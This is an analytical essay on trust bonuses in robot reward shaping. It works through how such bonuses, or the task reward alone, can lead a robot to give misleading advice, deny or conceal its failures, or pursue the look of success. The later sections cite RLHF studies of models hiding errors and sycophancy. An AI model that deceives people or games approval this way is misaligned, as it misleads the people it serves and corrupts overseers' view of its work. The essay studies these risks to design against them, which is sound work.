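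Average trust was 0.65 with the system that adopted the person's priorities, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the other two. Participants also followed its advice more often, at 35.6 of the 40 sites compared with about 28 with the others. Team performance didn't differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, whatever the system recommended.

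These figures fit poorly with the reverse-psychology model. If people complied with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise did the opposite, an average trust of 0.42 would mean agreement at about 17 of the 40 sites, but participants agreed at 28. The comparison is rough because a slider rating isn't a probability, but the result looks more like people using their own judgement when they doubt the advice. A robot working with such people has much less incentive to mislead them, so there is much less for the 2023 bonus to correct.

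Bhat and colleagues also define success differently. In their model, a recommendation succeeds if the recommended action is at least as good as the alternative by the person's own priorities, judged once the person knows whether there was a threat. For someone who cares more about time than health, "no protection" succeeds even when there is a threat. If a designer used the 2023 potential with this model, the robot would earn a bonus of ε times the share of recommendations that the person approves of in hindsight. The loss bound would still hold, but for the person who cares more about time, the bonus would reward advising against protection at every site, however dangerous.

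## Does the guarantee hold when trust is estimated and the human adapts?

The guarantee holds when the robot estimates trust, even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the bonus formula later subtracts the same figure it added earlier. It also holds when the person learns from what the robot does. It fails when the person responds differently because they know about the bonus. All of this assumes that the mission never ends or that the designer sets the final potential to zero.

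### A wrong estimate can be harmless

Since the robot can't observe trust, it has to calculate the potential from its history, the record of what it has done and observed so far. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the bonuses still cancel when the potential depends on the history of states instead of the current state alone. Their potential rises each time a learner reaches a subgoal, so it needs the history to determine how many subgoals the learner has reached. The proof is the usual one with Φ(history) in place of Φ(s).

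The proof does not require the potential to be accurate. Suppose a person's trust is 0.3, the robot estimates it at 0.8, and the potential is 100 times the estimate. With γ = 0.9, the formula adds 0.9 × 80 = 72 at the end of one site and subtracts 80 at the next. Discounted to the earlier site, that 80 is also worth 72, so the two terms cancel, and the estimation error cancels with them.

Real trust estimates contain errors. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to predict which of two robot motions a person trusted more while the robot helped them pour chemicals. It used measurements such as where the person looked, how quickly they reacted and how smoothly the robot moved. Its best version was right 84% of the time. If a designer built a potential from a program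 like this and kept the program fixed, its mistakes would not change which policy is best.

A wrong trust estimate can still make the robot plan badly, with or without a bonus, because the robot uses the estimate to predict whether the person will follow its advice. A potential based on history can also hinder a learner that uses only the current state, because the bonus for the same state then varies with the history. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee must then refer to whole histories, unless some summary of the history determines the potential. In the experience-based trust model, the tallies α and β are such a summary.

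### What goes wrong when the estimate is revised

The cancellation can fail if the estimate is revised after the formula adds it but before the formula subtracts it. Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.4 at the end of the fourth site, and the software raises it to 0.6 after the person fills in a questionnaire. The potential is again 100 times the estimate. The table shows what remains in the robot's total, discounted to the fourth site, depending on whether the software uses 0.4 or 0.6 when adding and when subtracting.

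| Estimate added after site 4 | Estimate subtracted at site 5 | Left in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −18 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The −18 arises if the software recalculates the current potential from the latest estimate before every step, which is an easy way to write the program. The +18 can arise when a learning program stores past steps and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma describes this error, in which the program recalculates the potential of the state the robot reached but keeps the old value for the state the robot left.

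Either error is large enough to matter. The 18 points at stake here exceed the 12.81 points the robot saves in the search mission by misleading a person whose trust is one third at a site with a threat probability of 0.06.

The two errors also create opposite incentives. If the software subtracts the revised figure, the robot gains whenever the questionnaire score is below the estimate, so it has a reason to produce signs that the estimator counts as trust, whether or not the person feels any. If the software instead rewrites the figure it added, the robot gains when the score is above the estimate, so it has a reason to please the person just before they answer. Neither behaviour necessarily helps with the task.

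The leftover amount affects the best policy only if the robot's behaviour affects the average revision. If the estimate always equals the true expected questionnaire result, given everything the robot has observed, revisions average zero whatever the robot does. The leftover amount then also averages zero, because this potential is proportional to the estimate.

Real estimators are unlikely to be that good for every person. If a revision were as large as 0.072, the experience-based model's typical error in Guo and Yang's test, about 6.5 points would remain in the total. A few participants' trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. With someone like them, each success could raise the estimate without raising the person's trust, and a robot whose software subtracts the revised estimate would gain reward each time a report brought the estimate back down.

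### Subtract the old figure and add the new one

The remedy is to subtract exactly what the formula added, even if a better figure has since become available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the bonus as

γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

where Φ_old(s) is the potential that state s had when the robot arrived there, and Φ_new(s′) is the potential of the next state when the robot arrives in it. The sum telescopes as before and leaves minus the starting potential.

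In the example, suppose the robot succeeds at the fifth site and the revised estimate becomes 0.62. The bonus is 0.9 × 62 − 40 = 15.8. Most of this comes from the questionnaire rather than the robot's actions at that site, but the robot can't keep it because the next bonus subtracts 62. The software should therefore store each potential when adding it to a bonus, and later subtract the stored value instead of recalculating it.

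Devlin and Kudenko tested the formula with potentials that contained no useful information. A simulated agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the program drew the potential between 0 and the square's distance to the goal, which on average encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. The agent learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without a bonus. These results show that an agent can settle on a policy even if the potential never stops changing, contrary to what some researchers had believed. A designer can therefore keep retraining a trust estimator while the robot learns.

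According to Bahrpeyma, the result depends on three conditions. The potentials must stay within fixed limits or, if the task ends, the robot's last action must not affect the final potential. Each potential must be known when the program uses it. The bonus must also leave the task reward and the dynamics unchanged, which becomes important once the person knows about the bonus.

The guarantee also depends on what drives the revisions. If engineers replace the estimator on a fixed schedule, the robot's state only needs to include the time. If the potential depends on the learning program's own parameters or stored data, Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that the best policy for the original task is unchanged. The bonus then depends on information missing from the task's states, so any guarantee applies to a much larger problem that includes the learner.

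A program that trains on stored steps can instead recalculate both potentials with the latest estimator, as in the last row of the table. Each version of the estimator then gives a proper potential-based bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But the rewards change with every update to the estimator, and the theorem doesn't show that training will still find that policy.

### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

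A robot that plans under uncertainty usually maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Fischer and Taş (2020), in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, define the belief as the distribution determined by the starting probabilities and all past actions and observations. A potential that depends on the belief therefore depends only on the history. Fischer and Taş cite the guarantee for infinite-horizon tasks.

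Many robots look only a few steps ahead, act, and plan again. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, added belief potentials to such planners to make them less short-sighted. In their test, an agent exploring a grid of rocks earned 10 for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving. An agent that looked only a short way ahead tended to leave early, because that reward was certain. With a potential that discouraged leaving before the agent was sure about the rocks, it earned much more of the original reward. The two other potentials they tried also helped at the shortest horizons and never did significantly worse.

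Here the potential is useful because it changes what the planner does. Grześ reports a later theorem by Eck and his co-authors that guarantees an unchanged policy only as the planning horizon approaches infinity. This is because each plan, like a mission that ends, stops before the formula subtracts the last potential.

For trust, this can make a short-sighted robot more honest. With the distrustful person in the unending search mission, wrong advice saves 12.81 at the site, while a potential of 300 times trust gives correct advice an average bonus advantage of 19.2. The next bonus cancels that 19.2, so a planner that looks far ahead misleads the person. A planner that looks only one site ahead doesn't account for the next bonus and gives correct advice.

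The short-sighted planner repeats this calculation at every site, so a longer mission doesn't weaken the effect, but looking further ahead does. Setting the potential at the end of each plan to zero would remove the effect, but the robot would then choose the same plan as it would without a bonus, which may be a poor one. Whether the bonus improves the task result depends on how well the potential predicts rewards beyond the planner's horizon.

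### What if the person knows about the bonus?

The theorem compares a task with and without a bonus, assuming everything else stays the same. In the search mission, this includes how the person's trust changes and how they respond to advice.

The theorem can still apply when a person adapts to what the robot does. For example, a planning model can account for what the drivers in the merging study learned about the trusted car by including their expectations in the state. The theorem then applies if the drivers would learn in the same way from the same behaviour with or without a bonus.

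The guarantee does not apply if the bonus itself changes how people respond. Suppose someone hears that the robot earns a reward for their trust, and their trust falls from 0.6 to 0.4. At a site with a threat probability of 0.06, under the reverse-psychology model, correct advice goes from an advantage of 7.68 to a disadvantage of 7.68. The best advice therefore changes, even though a potential-based bonus adds the same total whichever advice the robot gives.

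Under the disuse model, the same fall in trust does less damage. Correct advice is still best. The expected cost rises only from 13.16 to 13.63 if the prior intelligence is accurate, but from 18.39 to 21.46 if it wrongly puts the threat at 0.4.

Under the theorem, the best policy for working with the suspicious person is the same with or without the bonus, as long as they are equally suspicious in both cases. But a designer deciding whether to add the bonus has to compare a suspicious person with an unsuspecting one, and those are different tasks. The bonus can therefore make the team do worse by making the person suspicious, even if it doesn't change the robot's incentives.

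People might also react in the other direction. Someone who fully understood a potential-based bonus in an unending mission would know that the robot can't gain from their trust, so they would have no reason to discount its advice. Guo and colleagues' 2023 bonus in effect rewards correct recommendations, so a person who understood it might follow the robot more readily. There appears to be no experiment in which people knew that a robot was rewarded for their trust, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

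People could react this way without resentment. Losey and Sadigh's work shows how people infer a robot's objective from its actions, and what they infer depends on which objectives they consider possible. Once people know about a trust bonus, they may see a helpful act as an attempt to earn it rather than as evidence of a good robot.

### When the person also plans

Game theory can treat the person as a player who chooses a strategy. Its central idea here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

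In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Each player can have a different potential, so the result covers a bonus that only the robot receives. They also proved a converse, that for bonuses of any other form there may be a game in which the equilibria change. As Grześ recounts, Devlin and Kudenko independently proved in 2011 that the potential-based form is sufficient to preserve the equilibria when all players share one potential.

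The result holds because, if the person's strategy is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary planning problem in which the bonuses add the same total whatever it does. The robot's best response to the person therefore stays the same. The person's payoffs haven't changed, so their best response to the robot also stays the same.

The theorem covers a person who knows about the bonus if they care only about their own payoff and choose the best response to what the robot actually does. It doesn't cover someone who follows less advice simply because they dislike the idea of the bonus. It also applies to games where every player can see the state, but the robot can't see the person's trust.

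### How a retained potential creates a new equilibrium

The result again depends on what happens at the end. Grześ demonstrates this with a small coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe route, which gives both players 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each player chooses *a* or *b*, and both receive 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. A mismatch can't be an equilibrium, because the first player could have taken the safe route instead.

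Suppose the game ends after these choices and both players keep a potential of M for the mismatch, with a potential of 0 everywhere else. If M is large enough, the mismatch becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, any M above 20 is enough, since each player then gets M − 10 for a mismatch and only 10 for a match. Matching and playing safe then stop being equilibria.

A trust bonus normally goes to the robot alone, which sharpens the conflict. If only the robot keeps the potential and M is above 20, the robot gains when their choices differ, while the person gains when they match. In equilibrium, each must choose *a* or *b* at random, because the other could exploit any predictable choice. If the robot moves first, it takes the risky route, and the team's average task payoff is 0. If the person moves first, the person plays safe and the team gets 9. Setting the final potential to zero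 restores the original equilibria, including those worth 10.

### Which equilibrium do the players reach?

Preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the players reach. In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko had two learning programs play a version of the coordination game in which the safe route gave 5 and play returned to the start after each payoff. Without a bonus, the programs learned to coordinate on the payoff of 10 less than 10% of the time, probably because the risky route has an average payoff of zero while the other player is still choosing at random, so the safe route looks better early on.

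With random potentials, the programs learned to coordinate on 10 more often, even when the potentials favoured the mismatch (35 to 50 there, 0 to 15 elsewhere). The programs never settled on the mismatch, because the formula subtracted its high potential as soon as they moved on. The bonus changed what the programs tried during training, and therefore which of the original equilibria they reached.

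The change was an improvement here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. With a single learner, every task-optimal policy earns the same expected task reward, so it matters little which one the robot learns. When the human also adapts, however, equilibria can differ greatly in expected task reward.

The search mission has several equilibria if the person chooses a strategy instead of following a fixed trust model. In one, the robot recommends the better option and the person complies. In another, the robot always recommends the worse option and the person, knowing this, does the opposite. In a third, the advice carries no information and the person ignores it. The person can't gain by following uninformative advice, and the robot can't help by changing advice that the person ignores.

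Suppose the true threat probability at a site is 0.06 but the prior intelligence puts it at 0.5. If the robot gives honest advice and the person follows it, or the robot gives reversed advice and the person does the opposite, the expected cost is 12.24. If the person ignores the robot, they wear gear, and the expected cost is 50.66. A potential-based trust bonus preserves all three equilibria, including the bad one. It might help a robot and a person find the honest equilibrium while they are still learning about each other, but Devlin and Kudenko's experiments involved only programs, and people may learn differently.

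## When does a trust bonus pay for appearances instead of results?

A trust bonus rewards appearances when it gives the robot a net reward for trust and the robot can raise trust without doing the task better. Both conditions are necessary. If the potentials cancel completely, the robot gains nothing from a better impression beyond what the task reward already gives it, and if only better work can raise trust, the bonus rewards better work. A bonus for the level of trust leaves a net reward, as does a final potential that the robot keeps. Robots can raise trust without doing the task better by offering an excuse, hiding a failure or choosing easy jobs.

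### What the robot will give up for a better impression

Suppose the robot can take either the action that is best for the task or one that leaves the person with more trust. Let c be the expected task reward that the more pleasing action gives up, including any effect on later work. Let Δ be the extra trust it brings, and k the net payment for each unit of trust. The robot chooses the pleasing action if

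k × Δ > c

Suppose a robot can attempt a hard job worth 10 points, which it completes 60% of the time, or an easy job worth 3 points, which it completes 95% of the time. The hard job earns 6 points on average and the easy one 2.85, so c is 3.15. In the experience-based trust model, with weights of 10 and 20 and starting values of α = 100 and β = 50, the easy job leaves expected trust about 0.035 higher than the hard one does. The robot therefore switches to the easy job once k exceeds about 91 points per unit of trust.

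A trust bonus can also reward a robot for concealing failure. Chen and colleagues' trust-maximising robot, for example, kept the person from seeing it fail with the glass.

When c is zero, any positive trust bonus determines the robot's choice. After the last failure of a mission, an apology and an excuse have the same task value because no work remains, so the robot gives whichever message leaves trust higher. A smaller bonus makes the robot less willing to give up task reward, but it doesn't change this choice. Because the choice causes no performance loss, a bound on performance loss can't be used to detect that the robot has started to mislead people.

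### Four messages after a failed delivery

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan and colleagues measured how much such messages matter. Participants completed 60 trials of a simulated hospital job. In each trial, they either sent a robot to deliver medicine autonomously or steered it by remote control, and then did a counting task. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. The robot succeeded in 75% of autonomous deliveries.

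After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. A short explanation named the fault, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long one described the cause and what staff were doing about it. An apology came with a promise that the failure wouldn't happen again. In a denial, the robot blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient.

The researchers estimated from people's choices that those with high trust sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, while those with low trust did so about half the time. The trust estimates also rose with the trust participants reported after each trial. The table gives the estimated effect of each message.

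| Message after a failure | Probability that high trust survives | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology with promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at keeping existing trust, but it did not restore lost trust. Only the long explanation and the apology with a promise did, and neither did so often. If a robot's goal is high trust at the end and it has no work left to do, these figures imply that it should deny when it estimates the probability that the person's trust is high at above about 0.42, and give a long explanation otherwise.

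The researchers fixed the robot's success rate at 75% whatever it said, so all four messages could change trust without changing performance. This includes the long explanation, which sounds the most responsible. In one version, the robot said that a staff member had cleaned a smudged lens, so the error wouldn't happen again, but the next delivery was as likely to fail as before.

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 19 participants and excluded three who seemed not to take the task seriously, so the figures come from only 16 people. Even if all 16 had sent the robot alone in every trial, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each of the four messages if they were equally common. The real numbers were lower because people often steered the robot themselves. The difference between 0.88 and 0.83 could easily be chance, and a larger study might well change even the more substantial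 gap between 0.88 and 0.67.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. They see no ethical problem with a true denial, which is like a colleague explaining that nobody was there to take the parcel. A bonus that depends only on trust rewards both kinds of denial equally.

### One delivery left

With the same parameters, a bonus can change what the robot says. The researchers did not publish this calculation, and it leaves out the counting task. A delivery by the robot alone earns 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, and steering by hand earns 30. On a simple delivery, a person with high trust always sends the robot, so the team earns 12.5. A person with low trust sends it 51% of the time, so the team earns 0.51 × 12.5 + 0.49 × 30, or about 21.1, which is about 8.6 points more than with high trust.

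Suppose the robot has just failed, the person's trust was high before the failure, and one simple delivery remains. The table shows the expected score for that delivery after each message. The last column adds a 20-point bonus if trust is still high when the delivery begins.

| Message | Expected score | Expected score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| Short explanation | 14.0 | 30.6 |
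| Long explanation | 14.7 | 29.5 |
| Apology with promise | 15.3 | 28.7 |

The robot apologises for its mistake when there is no trust bonus, but denies it when the bonus is large enough. Denial earns 1.8 points less task reward than an apology and raises the probability of high trust by 0.21, so it becomes the better choice when the bonus for high trust exceeds 1.8/0.21, or about 8.6 points.

The robot apologises because, of the four messages, an apology is the most likely to make the person stop relying on it. If the robot succeeded on its own more than about 87% of the time, a delivery by the robot would earn more than one by hand. High trust would then raise the score, and a robot that pursued only the score would deny its mistakes even without a trust bonus, if people reacted to the messages in the same way. As in the search mission, the task reward alone can produce misleading advice.

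The counting task could also change the result if steering by hand distracted people from it. A missed count scored 120 points less than a correct one, so hand steering would lose its whole 17.5-point advantage if it made people about 15 percentage points more likely to miss the count.

With more deliveries left, the result depends on when the robot receives the bonus. If it earns the bonus at every simple delivery that begins with high trust, it switches to denying at 8.6 points, however many deliveries remain. If it earns the bonus only once, at the start of the last delivery, the bonus must also make up for the points that high trust loses in between. With two deliveries left and no discounting, the bonus must then exceed about 18 points before the robot denies.

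A bonus for high trust would also reward the robot for keeping people from steering it. In the fitted model, low trust could recover after the robot delivered alone, but never after a trial in which the person steered. The robot would therefore gain if it could persuade a doubtful person to let it deliver alone, even though steering by hand is worth more to the team.

### How well do excuses work?

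Results from other experiments are mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors restored trust more effectively than any other explanation. This supports the idea that a robot can benefit from shifting blame. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial did worse than an apology that accepted blame, and in some conditions worse than no attempt at repair. It also cites evidence that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler message would have. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation.

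The broadest evidence comes from Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect of trust repair attempts was so small that Esterwood called it not practically meaningful. This makes it doubtful that denial is generally the best way to protect trust.

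The incentive remains, however. A small effect matters little if the robot must give up task reward to produce it, because k × Δ will rarely exceed c. But most messages take almost no task reward away, so even a very small effect determines what the robot says. If apologies have the largest effect, a robot with a trust bonus will apologise whether or not it was at fault.

The risk of discovery is a better reason for the robot to avoid false denials. *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) found that explaining a violation as an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness measured. Explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only people's view of the partner's ability, not their view of its goodwill or integrity. A false denial is a choice, so being caught in one would probably do more lasting damage than the failure it covered up.

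Suppose a person who discovers a lie always goes from high trust to low trust. With the delivery figures, a false denial then keeps trust less often than a short explanation if the person finds out more than about 6% of the time, and less often than an apology if they find out more than about 24% of the time. A robot that expected its denials to be checked would give a short explanation even if its only goal were to keep trust. But it would need a model of how likely discovery is, and the bonus would still favour lies that people are unlikely to uncover.

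### When perceived and actual performance come apart

A simulation in which only performance changes trust can't reveal any of this. Guo and colleagues consider it a strength of the experience-based trust model that "it only requires the robot's performance as input". In this model, an excuse doesn't change the tally of successes and failures, so Δ is zero for every message and no bonus, however large, can make the robot offer an excuse. The bonus in effect pays for accurate advice, as the previous analysis of their method showed. That result follows from what the model leaves out, so it isn't evidence of how people respond to excuses.

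The model also assumes that the person sees each result correctly, but people often don't. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after different failures.

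| What the robot did | Average change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking up the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin instead | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin instead | +0.19 |

Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded. Only about 30 people saw each kind of failure, and the overall difference between the failures narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who isn't watching closely can still easily notice a clumsy movement but may mistake a smooth movement with the wrong object for success.

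Throwing away the thermos is arguably a worse task failure than leaving the bottle on the table, because the owner may lose the thermos, but it scores about 3.6 points higher on perceived reliability. A robot that couldn't grip the bottle and received a bonus of 10 per point would earn more by throwing away the thermos, unless the task reward penalised that mistake by about 36 more than the failed grip. If the task reward only recorded whether the bottle was in the bin, both failures would count equally and any bonus would favour throwing away the thermos.

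A robot's manner can also raise trust even when its performance is no better. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small robot that either offered encouragement and help when they seemed to struggle or mostly waited for questions. People trusted the encouraging robot more, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not reliably differ. This was a small pilot study without full random assignment. Encouragement may be worth having for its own sake, but a task reward that measures only accuracy gives it no value, so the robot's only incentive to encourage people would be the trust bonus.

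The gap was clearer in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), where people taught skills to robots that could not learn. People rated how likely a robot was to master the skill, and the average was 5.73 for a robot that showed signs of attention and imitated an engaged learner, compared with 2.02 for a robot without these signs. Rewarding a robot for people's confidence in its learning could therefore produce one that looks attentive but learns nothing.

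Combining different aspects of trust into one score makes it harder to detect when a bonus rewards appearances instead of results. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the robot apologized with a sad face and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task, mostly on questions about communication. A bonus based on the total score would reward an increase on those questions as much as an equal increase on questions about competence.

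### Evidence from training on human judgements

No experiment described here trained a robot with a trust bonus and then checked whether it had learned to make excuses, so the closest evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce answers the program rates highly. The reward depends on what people believe about the work, as a trust bonus does.

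Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of the work. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If evaluators see a log without errors and too readily assume that all went well, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

Their main theorem follows from simple accounting. On average, the reward that evaluators think a policy earns is

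true reward + overestimate − underestimate

If training produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but is really worse, its apparent reward minus its true reward must be larger than the best policy's. Either evaluators overestimate its reward more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or evaluators underestimate its reward less. Lang and colleagues call the second case overjustification, because the policy gives up true reward to make its good work visible. They compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

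Lang and colleagues contrast this problem with potential-based shaping because evaluators' mistaken beliefs can change one policy's return more than another's.

Later work found the same pattern in trained models. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised performance as evaluators perceived it by 9.4, while true correctness fell by 1.8. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given right after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Another language model played the evaluator during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

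Those people at first rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, but the outcomes were very different. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the buyer's requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement at a good price. The assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, and the one trained with outcomes averaged 0.43. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases with the first and 23% with the second.

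Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human feedback makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases when the original model's answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than its answers that correct the user. With stronger training, a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can be enough. The condition resembles the one for a trust bonus, where Δ is the extra trust that the pleasing action brings.

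In these experiments, though, the reward came from human or simulated approval. A trust bonus is instead added to a task reward that the designer measures separately. The task reward limits how much task performance the robot will give up for approval, but it gives no protection when the misleading action doesn't lower the task reward or when the task reward misses the same errors the person does.

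### Good work earns the bonus too

Good work and candour also raise trust, so a trust bonus doesn't have to make the robot favour appearances over results. In the delivery experiment, a success always preserved high trust and turned low trust into high trust with probability 0.21, about twice as often as the best message did after a failure. In the experiment with the bottle, people regained confidence in the robot once they saw it succeed. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, there was no evidence that people trusted it less than when it succeeded without failing first.

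Admitting a failure can also raise trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose in three of six rounds. When it failed to grip a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it significantly more if it admitted that something had gone wrong than if it carried on in silence. Admitting that it had frozen for 15 seconds made no significant difference. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to restore people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again.

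But the puzzle experiment also shows how a trust bonus could reward candour without rewarding useful work. One version of the robot said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. Another correctly named the fault and, for grip and placement failures, also fixed it. Trust was somewhat higher after the fuller response, but the difference wasn't significant. If the two really earn about the same trust, a trust bonus gives the robot a reason to admit the failure but almost none to repair it, so the reason to repair it has to come from the task reward.

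Candour can also be excessive, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the student. If a delivery robot gained more trust by explaining each fault at length, a large enough bonus would make it keep explaining while patients waited for their medicine.

The excuses available to a robot also affect how much the bonus rewards good work. In the delivery figures, a failure followed by an apology lowers the probability of high trust from 1 to 0.67, so avoiding the failure is worth 0.33 of the bonus. If the robot can deny the mistake instead, the probability falls only to 0.88, and avoiding the failure is worth 0.12 of the bonus. A robot that could reduce its failures by checking room numbers or driving more slowly would gain less than half as much from doing so when it can deny mistakes as when it apologizes for them.

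## How can a designer use trust without changing the task objective?

A designer can use a trust bonus to guide a robot while it learns or plans, as long as the bonus cancels out or fades to zero before training ends. The robot may then learn faster, but once fully trained it follows a task-optimal policy, even if that policy involves manipulation. A designer who wants a different policy has to change the objective or restrict what the robot may do.

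### A policy-preserving bonus works like a first guess

Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. After every step, a Q-learning program adds the reward it received to the discounted best estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The table needs starting values, which programmers often set to zero.

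*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Suppose one learner starts with Q-values of zero and receives the bonus, while another starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s and receives no bonus. Given the same experience, both change their Q-values by the same amount at every step. They also choose each action with the same probability under almost all standard action-selection rules, because those rules depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state.

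In the search mission, suppose α = 100, β = 50 and the potential is 100 times trust, which gives 66.67. The robot gives correct advice, which raises the potential to 68.75, and receives a task reward of −6 at the site. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is 0.9 × 68.75 − 66.67 = −4.79. The learner with the bonus started with an estimate of zero and its new target is −6 − 4.79 = −10.79, so its estimate was too high by 10.79. The other learner started at 66.67 and its new target is −6 + 0.9 × 68.75 = 55.88, so its estimate was also too high by 10.79.

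The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. If training stops early, the robot still acts partly on the guess. Suppose the robot is advising the distrustful person in the unending mission, with a potential of 300 times trust, and has learned the immediate loss from each recommendation at this site but nothing about later sites. It gives honest advice, like the short-sighted planner described earlier, because the guess makes the gain in trust look larger than the benefit of wrong advice. With more training, it learns that the extra trust is worth less than the guess implied and starts to mislead the person, so honest advice in an early test may be due to the robot's starting values.

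The most helpful first guess is the true value of each state, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes that Ng and colleagues suggested using this value as a potential. Under the disuse model, trust is usually a reasonable guide because higher trust tends to lower later costs. Under the reverse-psychology model, trust is misleading whenever it is below 0.5, because the person becomes more useful to the team as trust falls towards zero.

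A poor guess can slow learning badly. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when a learner has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high, each action looks worse after the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to others, and in predictable environments the search time grows much more slowly.

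### A conversion that failed

Most proposed trust bonuses are not potential-based, so an automatic way to convert them would be useful. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that learns a potential for each state-action pair, adjusting it until the potential-based formula reproduces the designer's bonus. They claimed that the best policy stays the same if the potentials start at zero.

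Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this is wrong. The bonus lowers the Q-value of each action by that action's current potential, and the current potentials differ between actions even if they all started at zero. The conversion also defeats its own purpose, because once the program has learned potentials that reproduce the designer's bonus, the robot is receiving that same bonus. Converting a level bonus for trust would therefore not change what kind of bonus it is.

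Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four squares. The learner earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and deliberately bad advice added 1 for every move away from it. Over 50 runs, the learner with the converted advice did not settle on the shortest route, and extra exploration didn't help. They corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the learner chose an action. With this correction, the learner found the shortest route, but when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice.

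### Giving the bonus and taking it back

A sounder approach is to give the robot the bonus and later subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version called PBIM that subtracts everything at the last step, so every policy earns a total bonus of zero. The same group's *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends this to generalized reward matching (GRM), in which the designer chooses when to subtract each bonus. The program must subtract each one exactly once and never before the robot has received it.

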